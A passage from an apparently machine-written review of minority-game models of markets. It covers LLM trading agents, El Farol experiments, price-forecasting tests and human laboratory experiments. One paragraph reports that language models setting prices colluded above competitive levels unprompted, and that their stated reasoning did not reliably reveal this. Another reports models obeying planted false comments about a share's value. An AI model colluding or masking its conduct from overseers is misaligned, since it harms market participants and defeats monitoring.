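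Chong and colleagues gave every player a private random number that it could use or ignore. The correlation between the stronger models' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The stronger models did not clearly regain their advantage in any of these groups, and when there was only one stronger model, it lost the advantage it had. The models rarely used the number to randomize their choices. The weaker models also received numbers, which changed their behavior too.

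The study covers only one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three games per setting. It supports the conclusion that copies of a model can crowd each other out, but it does not establish a particular threshold for real markets.

### When agreement improves prices

Different models can also act alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that followed from the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value. They then compared what remained, such as reactions to recent trends, and found closer agreement between models that were more capable on general tests. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

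Such agreement limits the benefit of using many models. If each model's remaining reaction has variance s² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated s² at 0.021 and the first term at 0.010. Averaging over 100 models would therefore leave a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if the models were independent.

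In another simulation, copies of one model traded a stock alongside traders who placed random orders. The stock's fundamental value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and the models received a noisy estimate of it. The price followed the fundamental value more closely when the models made up more of the market.

Agreement helps here because the forecast includes a price level, not just whether to buy or sell. Traders who think a share is worth $120 buy at $100 but have no reason to buy at $125. Their orders shrink as the price approaches the forecast, which is the kind of gradual reaction that Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem requires. But in the minority game, traders on the winning side consider value no more than those on the losing side, and agreement only makes the majority larger.

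The benefit disappeared when the information was false. In another set of simulations, all models read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of fundamental value was 25–30% too high. When the true value was $120, a trader who believed them would value the share at about $92 to $96 and sell it at $100. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large in markets with only language models as in markets with only random traders. Mixed, generic comments did not have this effect.

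The false comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test measures obedience as well as judgment. Because each simulated market contained copies of a single model, the simulations do not show that greater similarity between capable models makes markets riskier. With sound information, the three models' price errors depended mainly on how aggressively they traded. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, traded the most cautiously and produced the largest price error.

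### Language models at the El Farol bar

Several groups have put language models into versions of the El Farol problem. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. The models could talk to their neighbors and were not told to go to the bar or avoid crowds. In all 10 runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. When the bar became crowded, the share of models inside that chose to stay put at each step fell from 76.5% to 42.4%. The models could see whether the bar was crowded before they moved, so they did not have to forecast what the others would choose at the same time.

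In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), models chose simultaneously whether to go in, without communicating. With four players and room for two, more than two went in in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Coin tosses would have produced this result in 31.25% of rounds. The groups also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in their prompts, so model size may not explain the gap. In games with three players and room for one, overcrowding ranged from 25% of rounds with cautious personalities to 89% with optimistic ones.

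Coin tossing is a demanding comparison because it keeps average attendance at capacity, whereas the models' task was to win points. Staying home earned a point only when more than two others went. If all four players randomize so that going and staying earn the same number of points on average, each goes about 65% of the time, and the bar is overcrowded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overcrowded the bar at close to this rate, so their overcrowding need not reflect poor reasoning. The larger models overcrowded it more often.

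In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven much smaller and older models predicted demand for a shared resource. A separate program turned the predictions into choices, and in some versions each player gradually learned to follow or oppose its model's prediction. Diverse models with learning caused more overloads than players choosing independently at random when the resource had room for fewer than about half of the players, and fewer overloads when it had more room.

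In one version, a programmed grouping rule typically split the seven players into two opposing groups of three and one player alone. Johnson compares the sum of squares for this split, 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, with 7² = 49 for a single herd. The smaller sum explains why the split reduced overloads when the resource was scarce. This calculation assumes that the groups act independently. Under crowd–anticrowd theory, two groups of three that always did the opposite of each other would cancel out, leaving a total of only 1.

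### Acting alike without copying

Economists usually use "herding" in a narrower sense, to mean following other people's trades instead of one's own information. Language models seem to do this less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments in which each trader has a private signal and can see what earlier traders did. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. They abandoned it to follow others in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. Hansen and Lee induced more herding by telling the models to maximize profit.

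These results are compatible with those of Chong and colleagues and of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee's traders had different private signals, so relying on those signals kept their decisions different. In the minority game, everyone sees the same record, and traders who never copy one another can still make the same choice because they reason alike. The source of the information therefore matters more than the tendency to imitate. Ren and colleagues also describe a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. If many traders feed the same report to their models, acting independently does little to keep them from making the same choice.

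Experiments on bubbles have had similarly mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models usually kept prices near fundamental value in a type of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models' final wealth also varied less than people's, which suggests less variety in their strategies. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behavior across models in markets with six traders and 50 periods. It suggests that earlier experiments may have looked stable because they included too few kinds of traders.

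### Learning to hold back

Traders who use the same forecast could avoid crowding by trading less. In the capacity example, 20 traders who all sell earn nothing, but if they take turns so that only 10 sell each time, the group earns 100 points. A trader waiting their turn would gain 9 points by selling anyway, so the arrangement lasts only if the traders can discourage this, for instance by all selling for a while after someone sells out of turn. If they succeed, half of the predictable imbalance remains even though everyone in the group knows about it.

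Ren and colleagues review several experiments in which language models learned similar restraint when selling goods. GPT-4 models that set prices soon charged more than the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Models that chose how much to sell divided markets among themselves, which is closer to the capacity example. In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and regulatory oversight reduced the collusion. Reading a model's stated reasoning did not reliably detect collusion, since the model whose explanations best matched its behavior still kept prices above the competitive level.

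Colluding over a trading forecast is harder than colluding in a product market if many anonymous traders can enter, because newcomers can take the profit the group leaves. In the capacity example with 10 sellers, another 10 sellers from outside the group would reduce everyone's gain to zero. Collusion is therefore more plausible among a few large funds with private forecasts than among the many users of a public one. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' AI traders in a live market.

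## Using the game to forecast prices

Researchers have tried to forecast prices by fitting a minority game to a price series and working out what the simulated traders would do next. This works well when another minority game produced the series. On real prices, the reported success rates range from barely above 50% to about 70%, and none of the tests shows a profit after trading costs.

### When an observer can forecast the game

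The game's own series looks random, but Satinover and Sornette (2008) point out in *Cycles, determinism and persistence in agent-based games and financial time-series* that chance enters only through the coin tosses that break ties. Someone who knew every trader's tables and scores could calculate the next outcome unless it depended on a tie. An observer who sees only prices has to infer those tables and scores.

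In *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population* (2002), Lamper, Howison and Johnson tested how much can be learned from prices alone. They generated a price series with a grand canonical game of 101 traders, each with two strategies and a memory of three rounds. Scores covered only the last 100 rounds, and traders played only if one of their strategies had been right in at least 53 of them. They then treated this game as a black box and tried to forecast it with other games, which they called third-party games.

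The short scoring period helps the observer. Since scores depend only on recent outcomes, anyone who has seen the series can calculate the score of all 256 possible tables. The observer does not know who owns which table, but a random draw spreads them fairly evenly among the traders. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Among the tables that were right in at least 53 of the last 100 rounds, count those that prescribe buying after the current pattern and those that prescribe selling.
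2. Forecast an excess demand proportional to the difference. The more tables there are in total, the less certain the forecast. For example, 40 tables for buying and 10 for selling give the same forecast as 70 and 40, but with less than half the variance.
3. To look several rounds ahead, repeat the calculation for every possible sequence of outcomes and weight each sequence by its probability.

Lamper and colleagues tried different settings for the third-party game over 200 rounds, and the game that matched the series best had the same settings as the black box. They then fitted games to 3,000 rounds and examined the 20 largest moves in the next 2,000. For about half of these moves, the method predicted both the direction and the large size with little uncertainty. For the rest, the size was uncertain, but the method still predicted the direction with high probability.

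Large moves in such a market happen when many successful tables prescribe the same order, and an observer can see this in advance from the tables' scores. However, the observer in this test knew what kind of game had produced the prices, which nobody knows about a real market.

### Orders that do not depend on the next outcome

*A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems* (Andersen and Sornette, 2005) describes moments when an observer can forecast the price move after next without knowing the next one. It calls a strategy decoupled if its order two rounds from now will be the same whichever way the price moves in between. The table shows this for a strategy that sells after a fall followed by a rise and buys after every other pattern. The example comes from *Detecting speculative bubbles created in experiments via decoupling in agent based models* (Roszczynska,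 Nowak and colleagues, 2008), which applied the idea to experiments with people.

| Last two moves | Order after next if the price now rises | Order after next if the price now falls | Decoupled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall, fall | sell (pattern: fall, rise) | buy (pattern: fall, fall) | no |
| fall, rise | buy (pattern: rise, rise) | buy (pattern: rise, fall) | yes |
| rise, fall | sell (pattern: fall, rise) | buy (pattern: fall, fall) | no |
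| rise, rise | buy (pattern: rise, rise) | buy (pattern: rise, fall) | yes |

After any rise, a trader with this strategy will buy two rounds later. Suppose 70 of 101 traders use decoupled strategies, and 61 of them will buy while 9 will sell. This surplus of 52 buyers outweighs the other 31 traders even if they all sell. Andersen and Sornette call it a "prediction day" when the surplus among decoupled traders exceeds half of all traders.

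If traders picked their strategies at random, prediction days would almost never occur. About half of the 101 strategies would be decoupled at any time, and the surplus would typically be about 7, far below the required 51. But in a simulated minority game with 12 strategies per trader and a memory of three rounds, 17.5% of rounds were prediction days. Andersen and Sornette attribute this to herding, since traders who choose the most successful strategies end up with similar ones.

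Prediction days were more common when there were few patterns per trader, even though H is zero there. This is possible because H averages over every occurrence of a pattern, while decoupling depends on the strategies traders are using at the moment. The forecast is slightly less certain than Andersen and Sornette's definition suggests, because it assumes that the next result does not make anyone switch strategies. But its timing suits a speculator, because, as in the $-game, a new order can earn money only from the move after next.

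Andersen and Sornette fitted third-party games to the series so that they could find prediction days without seeing the traders' strategies. In simulated markets, the success rate on prediction days rose from 50% when the surplus among decoupled traders was small to 100% when it was large. On other days, it was not significantly better than 50%.

They also fitted ten $-games to 61 daily returns of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of US shares, and forecast its direction on each of the next 62 days. The forecasts were correct on 53% of all 62 days, 67% of the 39 days with the strongest signals, 82% of the top 17 and 70% of the top 10. Only the top two reached 100%. Random guessing would get at least 14 of 17 forecasts right about 0.6% of the time, but 17 days is the most favorable of ten cut-offs, and the test covers only about three months.

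### Replacing the game's record with real prices

Jefferies and colleagues describe the basic procedure for forecasting real prices:

1. Turn the price series into a record of rises and falls, with a coin toss whenever the price has not changed.
2. Show the simulated traders the last m real moves, and let them look up this pattern in their best strategies.
3. Combine their orders into a forecast of the next move.
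4. Update the scores according to what the price actually did, and start again.

This removes the feedback that defines the game. When Cavagna replaced the price record with random patterns, the traders' orders still determined which strategies gained points. Here, their orders affect neither the patterns nor the scores, so traders have no market impact and a successful strategy cannot become overcrowded. The game is reduced to a learning method that chooses among tables according to their past success. Jefferies and colleagues compare it to a system of genetic algorithms, which are search methods that repeatedly select, recombine and mutate the best candidates.

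A game might forecast real prices because they may come from a similar process. Johnson, Lamper and colleagues argue in *Application of multi-agent games to the prediction of financial time-series* that news is rare compared with trades, so traders' reactions to one another must cause most short-term price moves. A good success rate does not confirm this, because the method can pick up any regularity in the signs of price changes, whatever its cause.

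### Dollar-yen rates and the Shanghai index

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on hourly dollar-yen exchange rates from 1990 to 1999. The simulated traders' joint forecast was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% on an artificial random walk. Trading on the joint forecast also earned more than splitting the money among the traders and letting each follow their own forecast. With ten years of hourly data, luck is an unlikely explanation. But Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki point out that nobody can reproduce the result, because Johnson and colleagues have not disclosed the memory length or the numbers of traders and strategies. Johnson and colleagues mention a patent application for the method.

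Much of the success could come from a simple regularity in the data. Jefferies and colleagues counted how often each pattern preceded a rise or a fall and concluded that, with a memory of three hours, the best strategy was to bet against the last move. They write that the game was much more powerful than a simple running estimate of these frequencies, but give no figures. Neither article reports how often betting against the last move was right by itself.

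Johnson and colleagues concede that transaction costs "would be prohibitive". A 54% success rate earns 8% of the average move, assuming right and wrong forecasts involve moves of the same average size. If the exchange rate moves by 0.1% in a typical hour, a €10,000 trade earns 80 cents on average, while a gap of 0.01% between the buying and selling prices costs €1.

Gou's *Predictability of Shanghai Stock Market by Agent-based Mix-game Model* forecasts the daily direction of the Shanghai index in 2002 and 2003 using a game that mixes traders with majority payoffs and traders with minority payoffs. The mixed game was right on 59–62% of 200 days, compared with 46–52% for the same game without majority players. But a genetic algorithm had chosen the traders' strategies to maximize accuracy on those same 200 days, so these rates measure how well the model fits known data. The comparison also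 favors the mixed game, because the algorithm had not optimized the strategies for the pure minority game.

Gou then moved the 200-day window forward without changing the strategies. After a shift of 100 days, accuracy was still above 60%, but the algorithm had already used half of those days. After a shift of 215 days, which left no overlap, accuracy fell to slightly above 50%.

Gou's 2006 follow-up, *Deduction of Initial Strategy Distributions of Agents in Mix-game Model*, extended the period to March 2004. Across 390 forecasts, the mixture was right 54–56% of the time and the pure minority game 48%. Gou also divided the period into four parts and searched for the best strategies in each. Each set of strategies did well only in some parts of the period, so a forecaster would have to replace them as the market changed. Gou chose the strategies in hindsight, so the results do not show that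 anyone could have found them in time.

### Refitting the game every day

Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2010) avoided this problem in *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games using Genetic Algorithms* by fitting new games for each forecast. For each of 606 days, a genetic algorithm searched for strategies that made a game reproduce the latest returns of the Nasdaq Composite, such as those of the previous 25 days. Ten such games then forecast the direction of the next day's return. The table shows the average success rates for five types of game, all of which allowed traders to stay out of the market.

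| Payoff | All 606 days | 202 days in trending periods | 404 days in other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Minority, based on the next day's return | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Majority | 57% | 66% | 53% |
| Majority, based on the next day's return (as in the $-game) | 57% | 67% | 52% |
| Half minority, half majority players | 56% | 67% | 51% |

Wiesinger and colleagues compared these rates with 1,000 strategies that forecast at random. Over all days, at most 2% of the random strategies did better than the games. Outside the trending periods, between 7% and 33% did, so the games showed no clear skill there.

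For the trending periods, random forecasts are too easy a benchmark. Wiesinger and colleagues define an upward trend as a period with at least twice as many rises as falls, and a downward trend as the reverse. Someone who always forecast the trend's direction would therefore be right at least two-thirds of the time, about as often as the best games. They would need to know that direction, but a simple rule, such as forecasting the more common direction of the last 25 days, might often find it. Wiesinger and colleagues report no success rate for such a rule.

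The overall rates of 54–57% also depend on the choice of periods, because a third of the forecasts come from periods with strong trends. A trending and a non-trending period overlap by almost eight weeks in the spring of 1984, so some days count twice.

### One trader with every strategy

Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2013) asked which version of the game forecasts best. They began with an artificial series in which each value depended on the previous three and on random noise. The best possible forecaster would get the sign right 77% of the time. With the total number of strategies fixed, the game's forecasts were more accurate when fewer traders shared the strategies, and most accurate when a single trader held them all.

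In a group, traders with poor strategies can outvote a trader who has found the right one, whereas a single trader who holds every strategy always follows the best. With a memory of three rounds, the single trader chooses among 256 strategies, although a selection of 16 sufficiently different ones did almost as well.

With only one trader, the game reduces to counting frequencies. If every correct forecast earns one point, the best possible table lists, for each pattern, the move that has followed it most often. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki improved this method for changing markets by multiplying all scores by 0.97 after each round, so that a result from 23 rounds ago counts about half as much as a new one. When they changed the artificial series so that the best strategies became the worst, this version adapted much faster than the one that weighted all rounds equally.

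They also found that games with minority and majority payoffs forecast equally well, although the two produce very different markets when the traders' own trades set the price. When prices come from outside data, the majority payoff rewards strategies that forecast correctly, so the forecaster follows most of the traders. The minority payoff rewards strategies that forecast incorrectly, so most traders are wrong and the forecaster does the opposite. A successful forecast from a minority game is therefore not evidence that the market itself follows a minority rule.

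The payoffs did make a difference in the trending periods that Wiesinger and colleagues studied, possibly because they used excess demand directly as the forecast. The minority payoff then rewards strategies that pull the forecast in the wrong direction, and the genetic algorithm has to compensate.

Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki took real prices from intraday data on futures contracts on the WIG20, an index of the 20 largest companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. A single trader with a memory of one move was right about 70% of the time, and longer memories made the forecasts worse. A trader with a memory of one has only four strategies: always buy, always sell, follow the last move or bet against it. Betting against the last move was the best strategy throughout, and following it was the worst. The same was true of the five companies with the largest weights in the index.

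### Could bid-ask bounce explain the 70%?

Share prices can reverse from one trade to the next even if nobody changes their opinion of a share's value, an effect called bid-ask bounce. Suppose dealers buy a share at €100.00 (the bid) and sell it at €100.10 (the ask). The recorded price rises by 10 cents when a customer buys after another has sold, and falls by 10 cents when a customer sells after another has bought. If trades at an unchanged price are left out, rises and falls alternate perfectly, so predicting a reversal is always correct.

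Gubiec and Kutner (2013), in *Continuous-Time Random Walk with multi-step memory*, report that each price change has a clearly negative correlation with the one before it and almost none with earlier ones, a pattern they describe as universal across markets and shares. In the simplest model they discuss, a price change is followed by an equal move back with probability ε, and otherwise the next change is independent. If ε = 0.4 and independent changes go up or down equally often, a bet against the last move is right 70% of the time, with 40% coming from the equal moves back and 30% from independent changes.

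Bounce could therefore produce the whole success rate. It would also explain why a memory of one move was best, why betting against that move always did best, and why returns were noticeably autocorrelated only between neighboring observations. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki do not state how far apart their observations were, which matters because bounce becomes less important over longer intervals. But if the intervals were half an hour or more, such strong reversals would conflict with other studies, which find almost no autocorrelation at that scale. So bounce is the most likely explanation for most of the 70%, but this is not proven.

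Repeating the test with the midpoint between bid and ask would help settle this, because the midpoint does not bounce. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki suggest instead that the Polish market may be less mature than the London one, where no single strategy remained the best for companies such as AstraZeneca. The best success rate for AstraZeneca was 60%, with a memory of two moves, so simple bounce does not explain all of their results.

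If the 70% does come from bounce, most traders cannot profit from it. Suppose the last trade took place at the ask of €100.10, and a trader correctly forecasts that the next one will be at €100.00. If the trader sells immediately at the bid of €100.00 and buys the share back at €100.10, the trader loses 10 cents despite the correct forecast. Dealers profit from the bounce without forecasting anything, because they sell at the ask and buy at the bid.

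### A simple autoregression and trading costs

An autoregression forecasts the next return as a weighted sum of earlier ones, so it is a natural benchmark for any method that uses only past prices. Of these studies of real prices, only Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki's compares the game with one. On the WIG20 futures, a linear filter that used only the last return was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for the game. They do not say how uncertain this difference is, and they consider the filter good enough for these data.

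None of the studies shows a profit after costs. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki call their own forecasts "mostly useless" for building a profitable investment system. A profit would require forecasts at least two moves ahead, which they expect to be difficult because only neighboring returns were clearly correlated. An investor also needs to know how large a move will be, but the game forecasts only its direction.

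The forecasting tests do not support Yeung and Zhang's claim that sophisticated models based on such games "show a great potential over the commonly adopted statistical techniques" in financial analysis. The game's most distinctive contribution is the idea that some moments are much more predictable than others, and that decoupled strategies can reveal a move two steps ahead. Wiesinger and colleagues' much larger study does not settle whether this holds for real markets, because it counted forecasts for every day, not just prediction days. A stricter test would fix in advance the rule for selecting days, then compare the profit after costs with that of an autoregression that also trades only on its strongest signals.

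## Laboratory experiments with human players

In a laboratory, unlike in a real market, the experimenter sets the payoff and records every choice. Small groups playing the minority game coordinate about as well as players choosing at random, or somewhat better, mainly by repeating their last choice rather than looking for patterns in past outcomes. When the rules reward agreement, groups tend to produce long price swings and sometimes bubbles.

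### Groups of five

Five players who choose sides by tossing coins split three against two in 62.5% of rounds, split four against one in 31.25%, and all choose the same side in 6.25%. If a win earns one point, each player averages 31.25 points per 100 rounds. The maximum average is 40, which requires two winners in every round.

Bottazzi and Devetag (2002), in *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, had fixed groups of five people play for 100 rounds and paid a fixed amount for each win. They varied how many past outcomes players could see, and whether players saw only the winning side or everyone's choices. In every version, groups averaged more winners than they would have if players had chosen by coin toss. The record of winning sides also contained less usable information than a record of coin tosses, which has some regularities by chance. Seeing everyone's choices did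 not improve the results significantly.

Many players repeated their previous choice more often than they would have by chance. *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007) reports that players' choices were more closely related to their own earlier choices than to past outcomes. Traders in the model instead react to the public record, and their last order has no direct effect on their next one.

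Repetition can help a group coordinate. Suppose a group of five has split three against two, the two winners stay where they are, and each of the three losers switches with probability p. The next split is also three against two if at most one loser switches. This happens about 90% of the time if p = 0.2, but 50% of the time if p = 0.5.

Groups of five are too small to show whether people form the crowds that appear in the model when there are few patterns per trader. Even a memory of one round gives α = 2/5 = 0.4, which is above the critical value for large markets.

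### One person against 94 programs

In *The Interactive Minority Game* (2003), Laureti, Ruch and colleagues let website visitors play against 94 simulated traders. Each visitor saw a chart of the last 50 prices and predicted the next move, and the software placed the opposite order. By May 2003, people had played about 61,600 turns, counting only games longer than 100 turns.

| Market | Programs' memory | α | σ²/N | Typical human rank among 95 players |
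|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 rounds | 0.04 | 7.58 | first |
| Apprentice | 3 rounds | 0.08 | 3.71 | first |
| Trader | 4 rounds | 0.17 | 1.46 | first |
| Professional | 6 rounds | 0.67 | 0.25 | lower half |
| Guru | mixed | – | 0.24 | lower half |

In the Easy and Apprentice markets, people's choices followed patterns one round longer than the programs could remember. Savit and colleagues had found in simulations that these longer patterns are where usable information remains in the model's unpredictable phase.

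In the Professional and Guru markets, people largely ignored the price record and repeated their last choice about 80% of the time. They still did better than coin tossers. A likely reason is that the programs adapt to regular orders and offset part of their impact, as speculators do for producers, but cannot predict a coin toss. The programs' longer memory and the smaller price fluctuations both made these markets harder, so the experiment doesn't show how long a pattern people can recognize.

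A good player also helped the programs. When Peter Ruch, one of the game's designers, played 1,000 turns in the Easy market, volatility fell and the programs' average result improved.

### A tournament of written rules

The rules people follow are hard to infer from their choices, so Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014), in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, asked students to write their rules down. At the University of Amsterdam, 42 students played the five-player game for 20 rounds and then wrote programs to play it for them. Each program gave the probability of changing sides, based on what had happened in the last five rounds. Every possible group of five programs then played 100 rounds. An earlier version, *Evolution and Strategies in the Minority Game*, describes the experiment in detail.

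Four more tournaments followed at weekly intervals, with 32 to 36 entrants each. Students could first test new programs against those from the previous tournament. The top five entrants won €15 to €75, and twice as much in the last tournament. Students earned €58.70 on average over the five weeks.

The programs coordinated about as well as coin tossers, averaging between 31.1 and 32.3 points per 100 rounds. Bottazzi and Devetag's groups may have done better because the same five people stayed together and could adjust to one another, whereas each program played in more than 30,000 different groups.

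Individual programs' scores varied widely, from 19 to 43 points in the last tournament. About three-quarters of all submitted programs made some choices at random, which the model's fixed tables cannot do. In four of the five tournaments, programs that changed sides more often scored lower. One program that changed sides only after four losses in a row won a prize in all three tournaments it entered.

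The program that won the last tournament changed sides only after a win. This works well against programs that change after a loss, but five copies playing each other would lose every round after the first, because any first-round winners would join the losers and all five would then stay on the same side. Across 107 different programs, groups of five identical copies averaged 23 points, compared with 32 for mixed groups.

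Students learned little from one tournament to the next. Only 61% of returning students' new programs did better than their old ones would have done. Linde and colleagues then simulated an evolutionary process in which programs with above-average scores became more common. After 500 generations, only four programs remained. They averaged 38.4 points, and groups split three against two in about 93% of rounds. The most common survivor never changed sides after a win and usually changed with probability 0.2 after a loss, as in the example above. It had won only a fifth prize in the actual tournaments.

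Linde and colleagues also review an experiment by Chmura and co-authors in which people played in groups of three, changed partners after every round and could explicitly choose to randomize. Equal randomization best described only about a quarter of them. In *The Minority Game Unpacked* by Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2014), each of the three players was a team of three people, and the researchers filmed their discussions. Teams rarely randomized and increasingly focused on their own past choices rather than those of other teams, especially after successes. Devetag and colleagues conclude that their results support simple reinforcement learning models, in which people repeat what has worked. The minority game's traders also learn from past success, but they score whole strategy tables, including ones they haven't used.

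### Forecasts that lower or raise the price

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which people forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. A 2004 working paper by the same team, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describes the design. The 78 participants, mostly students, worked in 13 groups of six and forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds. They earned up to €0.50 per forecast, depending on its accuracy. They saw past prices and their own forecasts, but not other participants' forecasts or the price equation.

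With f as the group's average forecast, the two equations were:

- Commodity market (six groups): price = (20/21)(123 − f) + noise
- Share market (seven groups): price = (20/21)(f + 3) + noise

Expecting a high price leads producers in the commodity market to produce more, which lowers the price, and traders in the share market to buy more, which raises it. Without the noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.5, 60 is the only average forecast that equals the resulting price in either market.

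| Average forecast | Price in the commodity market | Price in the share market |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.5 | 50.5 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 70 | 50.5 | 69.5 |

Commodity prices fluctuated strongly at first but settled near 60, well before round 10 in most groups. In the share market, forecasts within a group converged almost immediately, but the price swung slowly around 60 or stayed away from it for long periods.

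The equations alone do not explain this difference, because if everyone had forecast the last price, its distance from 60 would have shrunk by about 5% per round in both markets, taking 14 rounds to halve. But a commodity group that agrees on 70 misses the price by 19.5, which gives its members a strong reason to change their forecasts. A share group that agrees on 70 misses by only 0.5, so its members can follow a shared trend with almost no error.

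Participants made similar errors even though they could not see one another's forecasts. Excluding the first few rounds and obvious slips, more than 60% of the squared forecasting error came from error in the group's average forecast rather than from disagreement within the group.

The commodity market resembles a minority game, because a forecast above 60 is more likely to be right when the others forecast below 60. The share market resembles a majority game. However, the commodity price responds gradually to forecasts, so everyone can be right by forecasting 60, as in Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem. Players in a minority game cannot all be right, so the stable commodity prices are no evidence that a minority game would settle down.

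Heemeijer and colleagues consider positive feedback typical of speculative asset markets. If they are right, the minority game describes such markets poorly, at least while traders are following a trend. But they assumed positive feedback in their experimental share market and did not test whether real share markets have it.

### Bubbles in the $-game

In *Short and Long Term Investor Synchronization Caused by Decoupling* (2012), Roszczynska-Kurasinska, Nowak and colleagues had 88 humanities students in Warsaw play the $-game in eight groups of 11. The students saw the directions of the last three or six price moves, their own last decision and their profits. Each received about $2 for taking part plus 1% of their game profits, typically about $6 in total.

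Seven groups ended up moving in one direction, six with constantly rising prices and one with constantly falling prices. In the remaining group, players seemed to sell after five or six rises in a row and buy after two or three falls, which stopped every trend.

Players had good reason to keep buying during these bubbles, because in the $-game all 11 earn the most if everyone keeps buying, and nobody has to find a buyer for overpriced shares at the end. The experiment shows that people can coordinate their buying without talking to one another, but it doesn't show that they would buy into a bubble that might leave them with a loss.

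To detect bubbles early, Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues fed the students' price record into 50,000 simulated $-games with random strategies. They compared the number of strategies in use that were decoupled in favor of buying with the number decoupled in favor of selling. In their examples, the two counts diverged before the bubble was visible in the price. In the one group without a lasting trend, the method predicted single moves two rounds ahead with 87% accuracy. The earlier version by Roszczynska and colleagues counted only moments when at least 98% of the simulated games were decoupled.

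The researchers also tested whether players in a bubble had stopped reacting to new information. In four groups, after at least 15 moves in the same direction, they secretly reversed the sign of the price change shown to the players. In two groups, the simulations indicated strong decoupling and the players did not react, as predicted. In the other two, decoupling was too low to make a prediction. Two successes are weak support, especially since an attentive player could also reasonably ignore one contrary move after 15 consistent ones.

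In simulations without people, between 54% and 57% of bubbles involved decoupling, so over 40% formed without it. But any run of m moves in the same direction counted as a bubble. Coin tosses produce such a run after seven rounds on average for m = 3 and after 63 for m = 6, so some of these bubbles may have occurred by chance.

Later experiments in Paris, described in *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, were more like a real market. Each of the ten sessions had ten students and lasted 60 rounds. In each round, students had 15 seconds to buy a share, sell one or do nothing. They read real economic news and learned that the starting price of €5 was correct, given an expected dividend of 10 cents. Students who made a profit shared €200 in proportion to their gains.

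Only one session produced a clear bubble, and another produced one about a tenth as large. The stated value, the dividend, the news, the option to wait and the method of payment all differed from the Warsaw experiment, so it is unclear which of these differences made bubbles rarer.

The simulations gave a strong enough signal for regular predictions in only five of the ten sessions. In the session with the clear bubble, all 46 predictions were correct, but forecasting another rise each time would have worked just as well. In the other sessions, about 64% of 80 predictions were correct. The article does not compare this rate with a simple rule such as repeating the last move.

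### Group size, time and the choice of payoff

In a small group, one person can move the market. If one of six forecasters in the share market enters a forecast that is 60 too high, the price rises by about 9.5. In one of Heemeijer and colleagues' groups, a single large error in round 7 set off wide swings. Forecasting experiments with up to 100 people have also produced bubbles, so small groups are not the only cause.

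Short experiments also make it hard to tell lasting swings from slow convergence. Heemeijer and colleagues saw signs that share prices might have settled at 60 if the experiment had run for more than 50 rounds. A market of people who forecast only the next price may also be less stable than one with long-term investors. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues derive that expectations affect the current price less when traders look further ahead, which should make prices less volatile.

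In *A theoretical framework for trading experiments* (2013), Soumare, Andersen and colleagues point out that players in the Warsaw experiment could base their decisions only on prices, because dividends played no role. They propose experiments in which traders must choose between following a price trend and relying on an asset's dividends. Traders would then decide for themselves when to join the majority and when to oppose it. In the minority game and the $-game, the experimenter makes that decision by choosing the payoff, so the results show how people respond to a payoff but not which payoff real traders face.

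## How well the models match market data

Only data from real markets can show whether traders there face a minority rule. Price data are weak evidence because extended versions of the minority game reproduce many stylised facts, but so do models with quite different traders.

A match between a model and a market can mean several things. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

1. The model reproduces the same qualitative regularities, such as fat tails.
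2. It reproduces their measured sizes, all with the same settings.
3. Researchers estimate the settings from data, and the model then matches statistics that they did not use for the estimate.
4. The model does this better than its rivals.
5. Its traders behave like real ones.

### Models and markets side by side

*Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (Cristelli, Pietronero and Zaccaria, 2011) and *Econophysics* (Chakraborti, Muni Toke and colleagues, 2009) review measurements from real markets. The table compares these measurements with four models. The first, from *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games* (Challet, Marsili and Zhang), lets speculators stay out of a market with producers. The second is Challet and Marsili's later simplification of the first. The third is the game with changing wealth, and the fourth is the speculation game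 by Katahira and colleagues, which uses the minority game's strategy tables but a different payoff.

| Property | Real markets | Model value | Model and choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
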